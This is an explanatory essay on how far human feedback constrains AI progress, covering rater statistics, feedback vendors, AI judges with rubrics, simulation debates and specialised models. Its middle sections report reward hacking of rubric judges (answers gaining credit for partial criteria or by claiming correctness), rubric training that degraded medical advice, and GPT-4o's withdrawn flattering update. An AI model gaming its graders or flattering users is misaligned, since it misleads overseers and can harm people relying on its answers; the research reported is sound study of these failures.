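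The margin between model versions can be small in practice. Before launch, Meta's raters preferred each new version of the chat model to the previous one only 50.2 to 52.5 per cent of the time. By the formula, confirming a win rate of 52.5 per cent takes about 3,100 comparisons, and confirming 50.2 per cent takes about 490,000. However, people can compare Meta's chat replies much faster than they can compare websites.

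The firm can get around this problem by hiring more people, since 30 of them could do 1,225 hours of work in about a week. It can also test several improvements at once. If each of five successive versions beats the previous one 52 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the last version a win rate of about 60 per cent over the original. The firm could confirm this with about 200 comparisons, but it wouldn't know which of the five changes had helped.

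### Detecting a gain and producing one

The calculation gives the number of comparisons needed to confirm that a model has improved, not the number of judgements needed to improve it. The firm might get a much better website model by starting from a newer frontier model, without collecting any judgements for training, and still need 194 comparisons to confirm the improvement. It might also train on thousands of choices and gain nothing.

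In one experiment at Meta, noisy human judgements were good enough to train a reward model but not to show that the training had worked. Three people judged each pair of replies. A model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair did as well as one trained only on pairs where all three agreed. But when Nie and colleagues used single verdicts to test the trained model, its accuracy was only 60.2 per cent, compared with 59.0 for the untrained model. On pairs with unanimous verdicts, accuracy rose from 66.8 to 71.0 per cent.

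How much does a model gain from more judgements? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a discouraging answer. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ limits how far training may move the model from its starting point, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

Intuitively, training on choices resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of a thousand draws usually beats the best of a hundred, but not by much. In experiments that increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, a $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fitted the results far better than a straight line. Over that range $M$ grows 500-fold, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40 per cent.

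The formula describes a single round of training from a fixed starting model, with pairs chosen in advance and a large reward model again standing in for people. It doesn't show that a steady flow of judgements would produce ever smaller gains over a product's whole life, because a developer can collect new choices on the improved model's answers and start another round. Meta did this for eight versions after launch, and seven of them increased engagement. Version 14, near the end, still raised the share of people who engaged by 8.8 per cent, so the gains hadn't faded, though engagement isn't the same as usefulness.

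Choosing the pairs more carefully helps too. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched the result of 200,000 ordinary choices with fewer than 20,000. Their method updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. It generates 16 answers to each question, uses 100 slightly different small networks to estimate how people would choose between them, and asks a person to choose between the two answers on which those estimates disagree most. For example, when the question is whether a comment is positive or negative, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is more useful than one between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing.

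At 15 minutes per choice, that reduction cuts the work from 50,000 hours to 5,000. Better software raised $g$, the gain per judgement in the earlier formula, at least tenfold. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but they got that figure by extending the curves. A model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the human choices, and real people are less consistent and get tired.

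Old judgements also lose value as the product changes. The reward model that Meta trained on data up to November 2024 correctly predicted 62 per cent of raters' choices in the December batch of its standard comparisons, and 74 per cent after training on that batch as well. Practice environments last longer. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers buy a copied website once and reuse it for later models.

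### An industry that sells expertise

Mercor, which began as a hiring platform, is now one of the largest suppliers of expert feedback. Its contractors include doctors, lawyers and writers. Its chief executive said in July 2026 that annualised revenue had reached $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier (Outlook Business, *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, relaying a Bloomberg report). Contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what customers pay, or more than $4 million a day. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, about double its October 2025 valuation (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026).

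At an assumed $80 an hour, $4 million buys 50,000 hours of work. If all of Mercor's contractors spent one day comparing websites, they could make 200,000 comparisons, as many as the ordinary method used in all of Asghari and colleagues' experiment. In practice, they work in many different fields and mostly give richer kinds of feedback, but the supply can double in four months.

Mercor's growth overstates the industry's, though. Scale AI, once the largest supplier, had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Kourabi and Patel. After Meta took a large stake in it, Scale lost most of its work for other AI developers, some of which are probably now Mercor's customers. Kourabi and Patel put the revenue of Surge, another big supplier, at close to $1 billion a year. Revenue can also rise because experts charge more, without any increase in the number of judgements.

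The market for practice environments had more than 35 young companies by January 2026. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace chat program, at around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a press report that Barber and Denain cite. That is small beside computing costs, which they put at about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026. Mercor, which already sold environments, bought the AI-training startup Deeptune in July. Mercor's chief executive had backed Deeptune, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

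Who buys the feedback also matters for the forecast. AI model developers supplied about 91 per cent of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a report in The Information (summarised in 茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). The companies that build general models are therefore buying most of the expert feedback that Mercor sells, including feedback on law and medicine, whereas 827a expected such feedback to improve specialised models. But Mercor expects startups and large firms outside AI to bring in more revenue than the model developers by 2028.

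### How many experts would one field need?

Developers seldom publish such numbers, but coding offers a rough guide. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. If contract law needed as many tasks, they would cost between $5 million and $49 million at $200 to $2,000 each. If each task took a lawyer ten hours to write, solve and test, the set would take about 247,000 hours, which is roughly three months of full-time work for 500 lawyers.

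The answer could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction, since nobody knows whether a model learns as much from a legal task as from a coding task. Still, a large developer could afford it, and there are plenty of contract lawyers. In a speciality with only a few hundred practitioners worldwide, the developer couldn't find enough people at any price. Mercor claims to have more than five million experts in its network, a figure repeated in TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. But $4 million a day comes to 80 cents for each of them, so only a small share can be working at once.

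Software has a public record of human feedback that would be hard to buy. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* counts 500 million merged pull requests a year in public code repositories. Each is a proposed change to a program that someone accepted. Programmers have published these decisions for years, often with the discussion that led to them. Law firms and hospitals keep theirs private, so in fields like these AI developers have to pay experts to recreate judgements that professionals already make every day.

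Paying more doesn't guarantee good judgements either. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts wasn't very hard, but they struggled to manage a growing number of them and check their work. One worried that contractors might be getting language models to do the work. Buyers also need graders that a model can't trick into giving a high score for a task it hasn't done, and developing these graders takes many rounds of testing. Good managers take longer to find than contractors, too. Quality control is therefore a more plausible bottleneck than the number of experts.

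Slow manual work can still add up to fast progress. *Large language models are general but not that general* predicts that such piecemeal improvements will "continue to drive rapid progress".

### What users' reactions are worth

Yopolo's objection in the Hacker News thread was about a different source of feedback, the reactions of millions of users. These cost a developer almost nothing and become more numerous as the product grows. Random noise in them isn't a serious obstacle. If the website firm lets visitors click on the site they prefer, and nine in ten click at random, a true preference of 60 per cent shows up as 51 per cent. The firm then needs about 19,600 clicks to detect it instead of 194, which a popular product could collect in an afternoon.

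Bias is a bigger problem, because more clicks only make the firm more confident in the wrong answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, which had started to flatter users. The company later said a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Nie and colleagues report that data on users' behaviour in Meta's chat product stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, so Meta used thumbs-up reactions only to help select training examples and relied mainly on trained raters for the reward.

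Users also give feedback during conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 real conversations and found that more than half of the users' later messages contained some feedback, such as a request to label the axis of a chart. Almost all of it was negative, and some of the praise came from people who had just persuaded a model to break its own rules. Training on the content of complaints improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

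Rough comments may still be useful for training. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) reports a mathematics test in which training on casual comments in the style of ordinary users raised accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 8.3 points for comments in the style of a professional reviewer. However, a language model wrote both kinds of comments, and it presumably made fewer mathematical mistakes than real users would.

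Developers often can't train on the most valuable feedback. When a lawyer rewrites a clause a model drafted, the correction contains knowledge that the developer would otherwise have to buy. But OpenAI and Anthropic have long promised business customers not to train on their data unless the customer agrees. Consumer chats are easier to use but contain fewer corrections by specialists. So $f$, the number of useful judgements a month, probably grows more slowly than the number of users. Some firms avoid the restriction by training models on decisions made inside their own products.

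People's actions can be more reliable feedback than their words. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies small models that learn from their users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. If a customer politely thanks a shopping assistant and then buys nothing, the missing purchase is the more reliable signal. A returned item or a cancelled booking can reveal a mistake that the customer couldn't see at the time.

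But such signals take time. The bakery can see within days whether visitors to its new site order more bread. A client who relies on a model's tax advice may not learn that it was wrong until an audit three years later. This feedback delay, the time between a model's output and a trustworthy verdict on it, is the part of the supply closest to 827a's fixed rate, because paying for more audits doesn't make their results arrive sooner.

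## Can AI judges, simulation or better learning replace human feedback?

Waiting three years for an audit would matter less if a model could learn tax work without the audit's result. Developers hope to need less human judgement by having AI models grade the work, letting models practise in simulations, and helping models learn more from each example. AI graders and simulations could raise the number of judgements a month, $f$, without more people, and better learning would raise the gain from each judgement, $g$.

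### Training with an AI judge

In 2022, Anthropic described an early version of AI feedback called Constitutional AI. People write a short list of principles, and a model picks whichever of two answers fits a principle better. A reward model then learns from these choices as it would from human ones. People still decide the principles but don't have to read every pair of answers.

General principles don't go far in professional work, since "be accurate" won't help a judge notice that a lease has no break clause. Researchers therefore often use a separate rubric for every task. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. In one version of their method, an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

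$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. An essential criterion has a weight of 1 and an optional one 0.3. A coding task with tests is just the special case of a single criterion that a program can check.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. They compared several sources for the training score:

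| Source of the training score | HealthBench result |
|---|---|
| AI judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI judge gives a mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The AI-written rubrics did about as well as the human ones, but only when the model that wrote them was given a good answer to the question. An expert can therefore supply one answer per question instead of judging thousands of attempts, which saves a lot of expert time. But an expert or a stronger model still has to write that answer.

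Some of these gains may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly, because that same small model gave both the training scores and the final marks in the main comparison. The gain over plain 1-to-10 marks was up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, but only up to 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test, where the score depends much less on the judge.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a way to save experts even more time. Specialists grade a small sample of a model's work, and the researchers turn those grades into a rubric that a model can apply to the rest. Adding the rubric improved every measure of answer quality, including scores from judges not used in training. The experiment covered only one dataset and one task, rewriting search queries, so it's too early to say whether the method would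 work for leases.

### Judges under pressure

AI judges can apply a written criterion about as well as experts do. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with medical and science experts. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement out of 100 that weights met and missed criteria equally. Human graders agree with each other about as much.

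But a judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly during training, because a model can over-optimise for its scores, just as it can for a reward model's. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training models with one judge and checking the results with the three frontier models. Among the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met, they measured the share on which all three frontier models disagreed with it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

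Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, only implied the required point, or only mentioned the right general topic. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder trick, where answers gain marks by claiming to be correct. The paper's remedy is to make the judge quote the lines that satisfy each criterion.

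The same experiment had a problem that also occurs with automatic checkers. At one point in training, all eight answers got full marks in 41.2 per cent of groups, so the model could learn nothing more from the rubric in those groups.

### What a rubric leaves out

A strong judge with a poor rubric can still make a model worse. After training a model with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three frontier models to compare its medical answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they weren't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

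A likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer, but very hard to list every way it could mislead or ramble. Training on such rubrics encourages a model to add material.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics. Its score on detailed rubrics of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had written, and that training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One such criterion was whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

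The way the points add up explains part of this. Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby gives equal weight to five criteria: say when the baby needs urgent care, ask the baby's age, and mention fluids, light clothing and thermometers. A short answer that does only the first two gets 0.4. A long answer that does everything except say when the baby needs urgent care gets 0.8.

The proposed fix is to group related criteria and give credit only if the answer meets every criterion in a group. If the warning and the question about age form one group, the long answer's score drops to 0.6, still above the short answer's 0.4. In practice, grouping combined with clauses that cancel a group's credit for serious faults raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the original 54.1.

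The results were much better in writing. Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing in at least 98 per cent of comparisons. If human readers agreed, rubric training could fix the clumsy prose that 827a complained about. But AI judges can disagree about the same texts. In science, one of the two preferred the original model in 1 per cent of comparisons and the other in 90 per cent. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the choice of judge also affects the trained model, even when the rubric stays the same. Another reason to be cautious about AI judges is METR's finding that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

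These experiments used small models, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and AI judges rather than clinicians gave the final scores. Large developers have better judges and can combine rubrics with other training. Still, the medical failure was visible only because physicians had written criteria that training didn't use. AI judges can multiply expert feedback many times over, but a developer needs some fresh human judgement to check whether the rubric still measures what people want. This check requires much less human judgement than scoring every output, so AI judges seriously weaken the assumption of a fixed rate.

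### Reed's case against simulation

Developers can produce unlimited synthetic data (training material generated by a model) in fields with automatic checks. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of mathematics, where an AI writes many problems and answers and the developer keeps those that pass the check. Reed doubts this can work in most other fields. He is arguing against the idea that AI systems that automate AI research would soon surpass humans at everything, but his premises also apply to 827a's forecast.

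He first claims that skill needs practice. Models could outscore law graduates on the bar exam long before they could work as lawyers, which suggests that they learn little beyond what they practise. The rapid rise in GDPval scores may be evidence against this, though the cause of the rise is unclear.

Reed also argues that developers lack the records a model would need to practise most jobs. The internet has plenty of writing about how to do tasks, but few records of people doing them. He compares training on such text to learning chess from commentary without seeing a game. Claude, for instance, can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Code is the main exception, because the code online is itself the work that programmers do.

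Other jobs fall in between. Thousands of leases are public, and a lease is part of a lawyer's finished work. But the public record doesn't include a phone call in which a tenant gives up a parking space to get a lower rent. A model could learn to draft leases from published ones and still be poor at negotiating them.

Reed then says that more efficient learning won't help, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist. It's true that even a model that needs a thousand times less data can't learn from none, but developers can usually collect some. If a model could learn negotiation from 50 recorded deals instead of 50,000, developers would still have to wait for someone to record them, but not for long.

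He thinks simulation can't fill the gap, for two reasons. First, a model that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether simulated practice is making it better, just as automatic graders approve code that a project's maintainers would reject. Second, some of the information doesn't exist until people act in a market. For example, nobody can look up how much customers will like a product before anyone has offered it to them. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the related argument that no central planner can gather everything buyers and sellers know, because much of it comes out only when they trade. Reed spends weeks preparing for games of Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, but his plans are useless after about five minutes because the other players don't do what he planned for.

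The market argument is strongest for new products. It's weaker for a bakery's website, since thousands of shops already have records of which pages led to orders, and a simulator built on those records might be good enough for practice. Simulators can also be corrected over time. In the MIT robotics experiment, videos of failed robots helped the AI agents fix their simulator. But customers' tastes change, so a simulator of customers would need new data regularly.

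Reed concludes that in most fields other than coding, models will become highly skilled only after firms put them to work and share the results. AI companies could instead recreate parts of the economy themselves, for example by building factories and having workers wear cameras, but he expects that to be slow and expensive too. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts severely limits this work. His company needs experts who are very good at attacking AI systems.

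If Reed is right, then 827a is right that outside feedback matters. But 827a could still be wrong that progress will be linear, because the number of firms that use the models and share their data could grow quickly.

### How much more data do models need than people?

Patel asks why AI developers need so much data. In December 2025 he described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model to do it.

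Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. A new employee needs a few examples and corrections to learn how this laboratory prepares its slides, then moves on to the next small task. If every such task needs its own dataset and training run, automating the task costs more than it saves. He thinks most jobs involve many such tasks, which change from day to day.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person who hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens (words or fragments of words) by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion is 50,000 times what a person gets, and 200 trillion is a million times. Patel rejects the explanation that evolution did the rest of the training, because the human genome is only about three gigabytes and a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes.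 People who are born deaf take in far fewer words and are no less intelligent.

One hope is that larger models will close the gap, since they learn more from the same text. Patel answers that even unlimited size would cut the data a model needs only by a factor of about ten. This can be checked with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after one of their models:

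$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments.

The computing cost of training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. For a given budget, the loss is lowest when a small shift of resources from data to size, or back, makes no difference. That happens when

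$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

so the size term $A/N^{\alpha}$ equals $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term $B/D^{\beta}$. Now give the model unlimited parameters. The size term disappears, and a smaller amount of data, $D'$, is enough to reach the same loss:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

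Rearranging gives the saving:

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the published values $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the model needs about 8.5 times less data. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found errors in these estimates and revised them to about 0.348 and 0.366, which lowers the factor to about 7.1. Patel's "factor of ~10" therefore slightly overstates how much data large models save.

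The calculation assumes that the developer started with the best split of the budget. But many developers train smaller models on more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with a third of the recommended parameters and three times the data, the saving would be about 26-fold with the corrected constants. That is more than Patel allows, but far smaller than the 50,000-fold gap. The formula describes only one family of training methods, so it doesn't rule out a better method.

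Patel also explains why inefficient training can be worth the money. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model learns once and then works in billions of sessions. The earlier rough estimate of up to $49 million for a set of contract-law tasks comes to about five cents per use over a billion uses. But a laboratory that paid $50,000 to train a model on its own slides and had only 1,000 to classify would pay $50 per slide.

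This makes 827a's forecast more precise. Useful progress should be fast on tasks that millions of people share, even if each task takes a lot of expert feedback, but slow on tasks specific to one laboratory or firm, unless models become able to learn them on the job.

### Forethought's reply

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts that today's models need enormous amounts of data. It expects that to change once AI systems can do AI research. Each generation of systems would then help build a better one, even with roughly the same hardware, and one result would be a learning method at least as efficient as a person's.

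Forethought argues that a learning method developed on simulated tasks could still work in a real office, because a learning algorithm can transfer to tasks where a trained model would fail. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Engineers designed the transformer, the network structure behind language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory.

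The analysis gives four ways to reach human efficiency. Researchers could find better algorithms for training a model from scratch. They could improve in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from the material in its context without changing its parameters. They could have models produce large amounts of practice material from a small amount of real data. Or they could look for an approach quite different from today's neural networks.

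To check that a method works widely, AI systems would develop it on one set of digital tasks and test it on very different ones. For example, they might develop it on code and mathematics, then test whether it works for learning a complicated computer game, specialised accounting software or an old government IT system. They would repeat this until they found a method that worked on all the digital tasks, and add a few real-world tasks as a further check.

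Gathering data for each job would then take months. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Many firms would refuse to share such records, since their methods distinguish them from competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay them very well, or promise that a model trained on a firm's records would work only for that firm. Once one firm agreed, its competitors would struggle to keep refusing. In competitive industries, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work within a year of the burst of automated research.

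Forethought does expect data to slow progress. Today's models understand current AI methods because people have written millions of pages about them, and nobody will have written about methods that an AI has just invented. Training data will also become harder to improve once models are better than the experts who now write it. Forethought argues that these problems would make every step longer, but each step would still be quicker than the one before. For example, two steps that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and six weeks.

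Forethought's biggest concession is that developers may need to collect data for most parts of AI research before they can automate it, because practice in one area still seems to help only modestly in others. Forethought thinks this could cause a significant delay, and it is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency. Its argument therefore has little bearing on the end of 2026, and useful progress could slow for some years before the acceleration it predicts.

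### Can an AI find the method without leaving the data centre?

Reed and Forethought disagree mainly about whether automated researchers could recognise a good learning method without testing it on real work. Reed thinks they couldn't, because they would have no way to choose between two methods without a realistic range of problems to test them on. Forethought thinks computers already offer a wide enough range, and that AI research is itself real work that the developers have full access to.

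Forethought's examples support its claim that learning algorithms transfer, but most of them don't show efficient learning. AlphaZero needed a perfect simulator and millions of practice games for each new game. The transformer works with many kinds of data but needs huge amounts of each. Human learning is the only example that is both general and efficient, and it evolved in the real world over a very long time. It shows that such a method is possible, but not that anyone could find it using digital tasks alone.

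Some evidence suggests that AI systems can improve training methods when success is easy to measure. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then let an AI agent work on it overnight. The agent found improvements he had missed. But it was adjusting an existing method to improve a clear score, which is far easier than inventing a method that can learn a laboratory's habits from a few corrections. Karpathy doubts that such gains will carry over smoothly to fields where success is harder to measure.

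Researchers could test this more directly by choosing learning methods on digital tasks alone, then checking whether the best ones also learn real jobs faster, such as sorting a laboratory's slides or handling a firm's invoices. If the ranking on digital tasks usually predicted the ranking on real ones, Reed's objection would be much weaker.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from its work after release, would help most with the biologist's slides. Today developers usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. The model can use notes and earlier messages, but it doesn't build up skill as an employee does over months. Simply continuing to train it is risky because new lessons can overwrite old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

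Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a very simple network. The researchers prevented much of this decline by regularly resetting a small share of the least-used units, a method they named continual backpropagation.

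Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who worked on that research, has since founded a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton claims that the ideas behind continual backpropagation can completely cure catastrophic forgetting. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it showed that small networks could keep learning new tasks, not that they remembered old ones. Large language models may also behave differently from small networks.

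Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning during 2026, but thought human-level ability might take another five to ten years. He also expected diminishing returns, because the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work but the millionth would seldom meet anything new. A commenter on his essay pointed out that each copy of a model doesn't have to learn as efficiently as a person. If tens of thousands of copies pool their experience, they could learn a common job faster than a human, even if they need 1,000 times as much data. That wouldn't work for the macrophage slides, because only one laboratory has them.

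Patel relays AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might be deployed in different jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model. One accountant's correction could then improve the central model for every other firm that uses it, if the accountant's firm agreed to share the correction.

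## Do specialised models need their own slow path of improvement?

If specialised agents passed everything they learned to one central model, as Millidge suggests, specialised and general models would improve together. 827a expects them to drift apart, because specialised models have to wait for feedback from their own field. Whether they do depends partly on how firms specialise a model and how much of that work they must repeat when a better base model (the general model they start from) comes out.

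### How firms specialise a model

Suppose an accountancy firm wants a model to prepare tax returns. The quickest approach is to write instructions, connect the model to the firm's tax software and have it look up the relevant rules before it answers, without changing the model's parameters. A guest on Sequoia Capital's *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models* recommends starting this way and training a model only later.

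The firm could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of good returns. Many firms train only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model, and leave the original parameters unchanged. Experts have to write or check at least some of the examples. The investment firm Bridgewater had non-experts label its training data, trained a model on those labels, and then sent experts only the examples where the model's answer differed from the label.

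With distillation, a larger model would prepare the returns and the firm would train a smaller one on them. This takes very little new human judgement if the larger model already does the work well. RL needs practice tasks and a way to score them. InfoQ's *Fine Tuning the Enterprise* describes an OpenAI service that trains models with a customer's own scoring rules. The number of tasks can be fairly small. Mercor (2026), which sells such tasks, reports that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work.

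| Method | New human judgement | When the base model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tools and documents | Test cases and a review of the results | Rerun the tests and adjust the instructions |
| Fine-tuning | Checked examples, often hundreds or thousands | Train again on the same examples |
| Distillation | Spot checks of the larger model's work | Train the new small model on the larger model's outputs |
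| RL on the product's own tasks | Tasks and a scoring rule, or users' decisions | Train again with the same tasks and scoring rule |

Switching to a new base model therefore takes mainly computing and engineering time, because the firm can reuse most of the human work. If the firm does no training of its own, switching can be very quick. According to OpenAI, the customer-service software company Intercom had test results for GPT-4.1 within 48 hours of its release and moved from GPT-4 in days. Users' reactions are harder to reuse, because they are about the old model's answers and the new model makes different mistakes.

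### General models that caught up

A specialised model can also fall behind while its owner is still improving it. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained from scratch on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. Later that year, Li and colleagues compared published results on multi-step arithmetic questions about company reports. BloombergGPT had answered 43 per cent correctly, and GPT-4, a general model, 76 per cent. Skill at reading and arithmetic apparently mattered more than familiarity with finance.

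The same thing happened in medicine. Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Before the end of 2023, Microsoft researchers got 90.2 per cent from GPT-4 by changing only its prompts. Two years later, Vishwanath and colleagues tested two products for clinicians and three general models on 1,000 medical items, and the general models did better.

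These comparisons favour general models partly because exam-style questions reward broad knowledge. According to R&D World's report on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, nearly half of more than 500 clinical AI studies relied on such questions, and only 5 per cent used real clinical data. A specialised model might still be better at following one hospital's procedures, which no exam covers.

Legal work gives a more mixed result. Mercor reports that an open model trained on about 2,000 cases came first in corporate law on APEX-Agents and fourth overall. It had been 17th before the training. Robinson (2026) found in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* that the model also improved on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on, by 5.7 points on one of them, so the training taught it something more general than how to pass one test. But the ranking dates from February 2026, and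 the model may not have stayed first for long.

### Small models that win

Biology offers better evidence that specialised models can stay ahead. MSA Pairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, which tests predictions of how mutations affect proteins. GPN-Star, a genetics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed a model nearly 200 times larger, according to R&D World.

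Both models compare related sequences from many species. If a position in a protein has hardly changed over millions of years, a mutation there is probably harmful. The comparison gives them information that a larger model would otherwise have to memorise.

These results support only part of 827a's argument. The losing models were mainly other biology models, not general chatbots, so the results show the value of good design more than that of specialising. The winners also learned from sequence databases and didn't need people to rate their answers. Progress on such models therefore doesn't depend on customers' approval, though it may depend on new sequences, laboratory measurements and better designs.

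In a Sequoia Capital podcast, engineers from the coding company Cursor and its partner Fireworks make a similar argument for specialising language models. They argue that a model's parameters can store only a limited amount, so a model that uses all of them for software engineering should be better at it and cheaper to run. This is plausible when two models are the same size, but a frontier model may have so many more parameters that it can use most of them for other things and still match the specialised model at software engineering.

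### Corrections without people

If a small model needs corrections in its own field, they don't have to come from a person. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Learn from Weaknesses*, trained small models to operate desktop programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Their method, LearnWeak, treats each program as a separate field:

1. People write ten simple tasks for the program and prepare the files, which takes less than two hours.
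2. A large model (the teacher) and a small one (the student) both attempt every task, and a third model, GPT-5-mini, judges each attempt from the screenshots.
3. The software keeps the tasks where the teacher succeeded and the student failed. GPT-5-mini summarises the student's mistakes and writes new tasks, some aimed at those mistakes and others at unexplored parts of the program.
4. After five rounds, the software goes through the teacher's successful attempts one step at a time and asks the student what it would do next. Wherever the two differ, training makes the teacher's action more likely and the student's less likely.

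The corrections therefore come from a model that can already do the task. The final training sets for four of the programs contained only 22 to 52 attempts each, and training took under five hours on a single graphics chip.

With training, an 8-billion-parameter student's average success rate across eight programs rose from 50.69 to 62.24 per cent, slightly below the 63.80 per cent of its 32-billion-parameter teacher. The student finished ahead of the teacher in three of the programs: the image editor Gimp, the code editor VSCode and the email program Thunderbird, where it had already been ahead before training.

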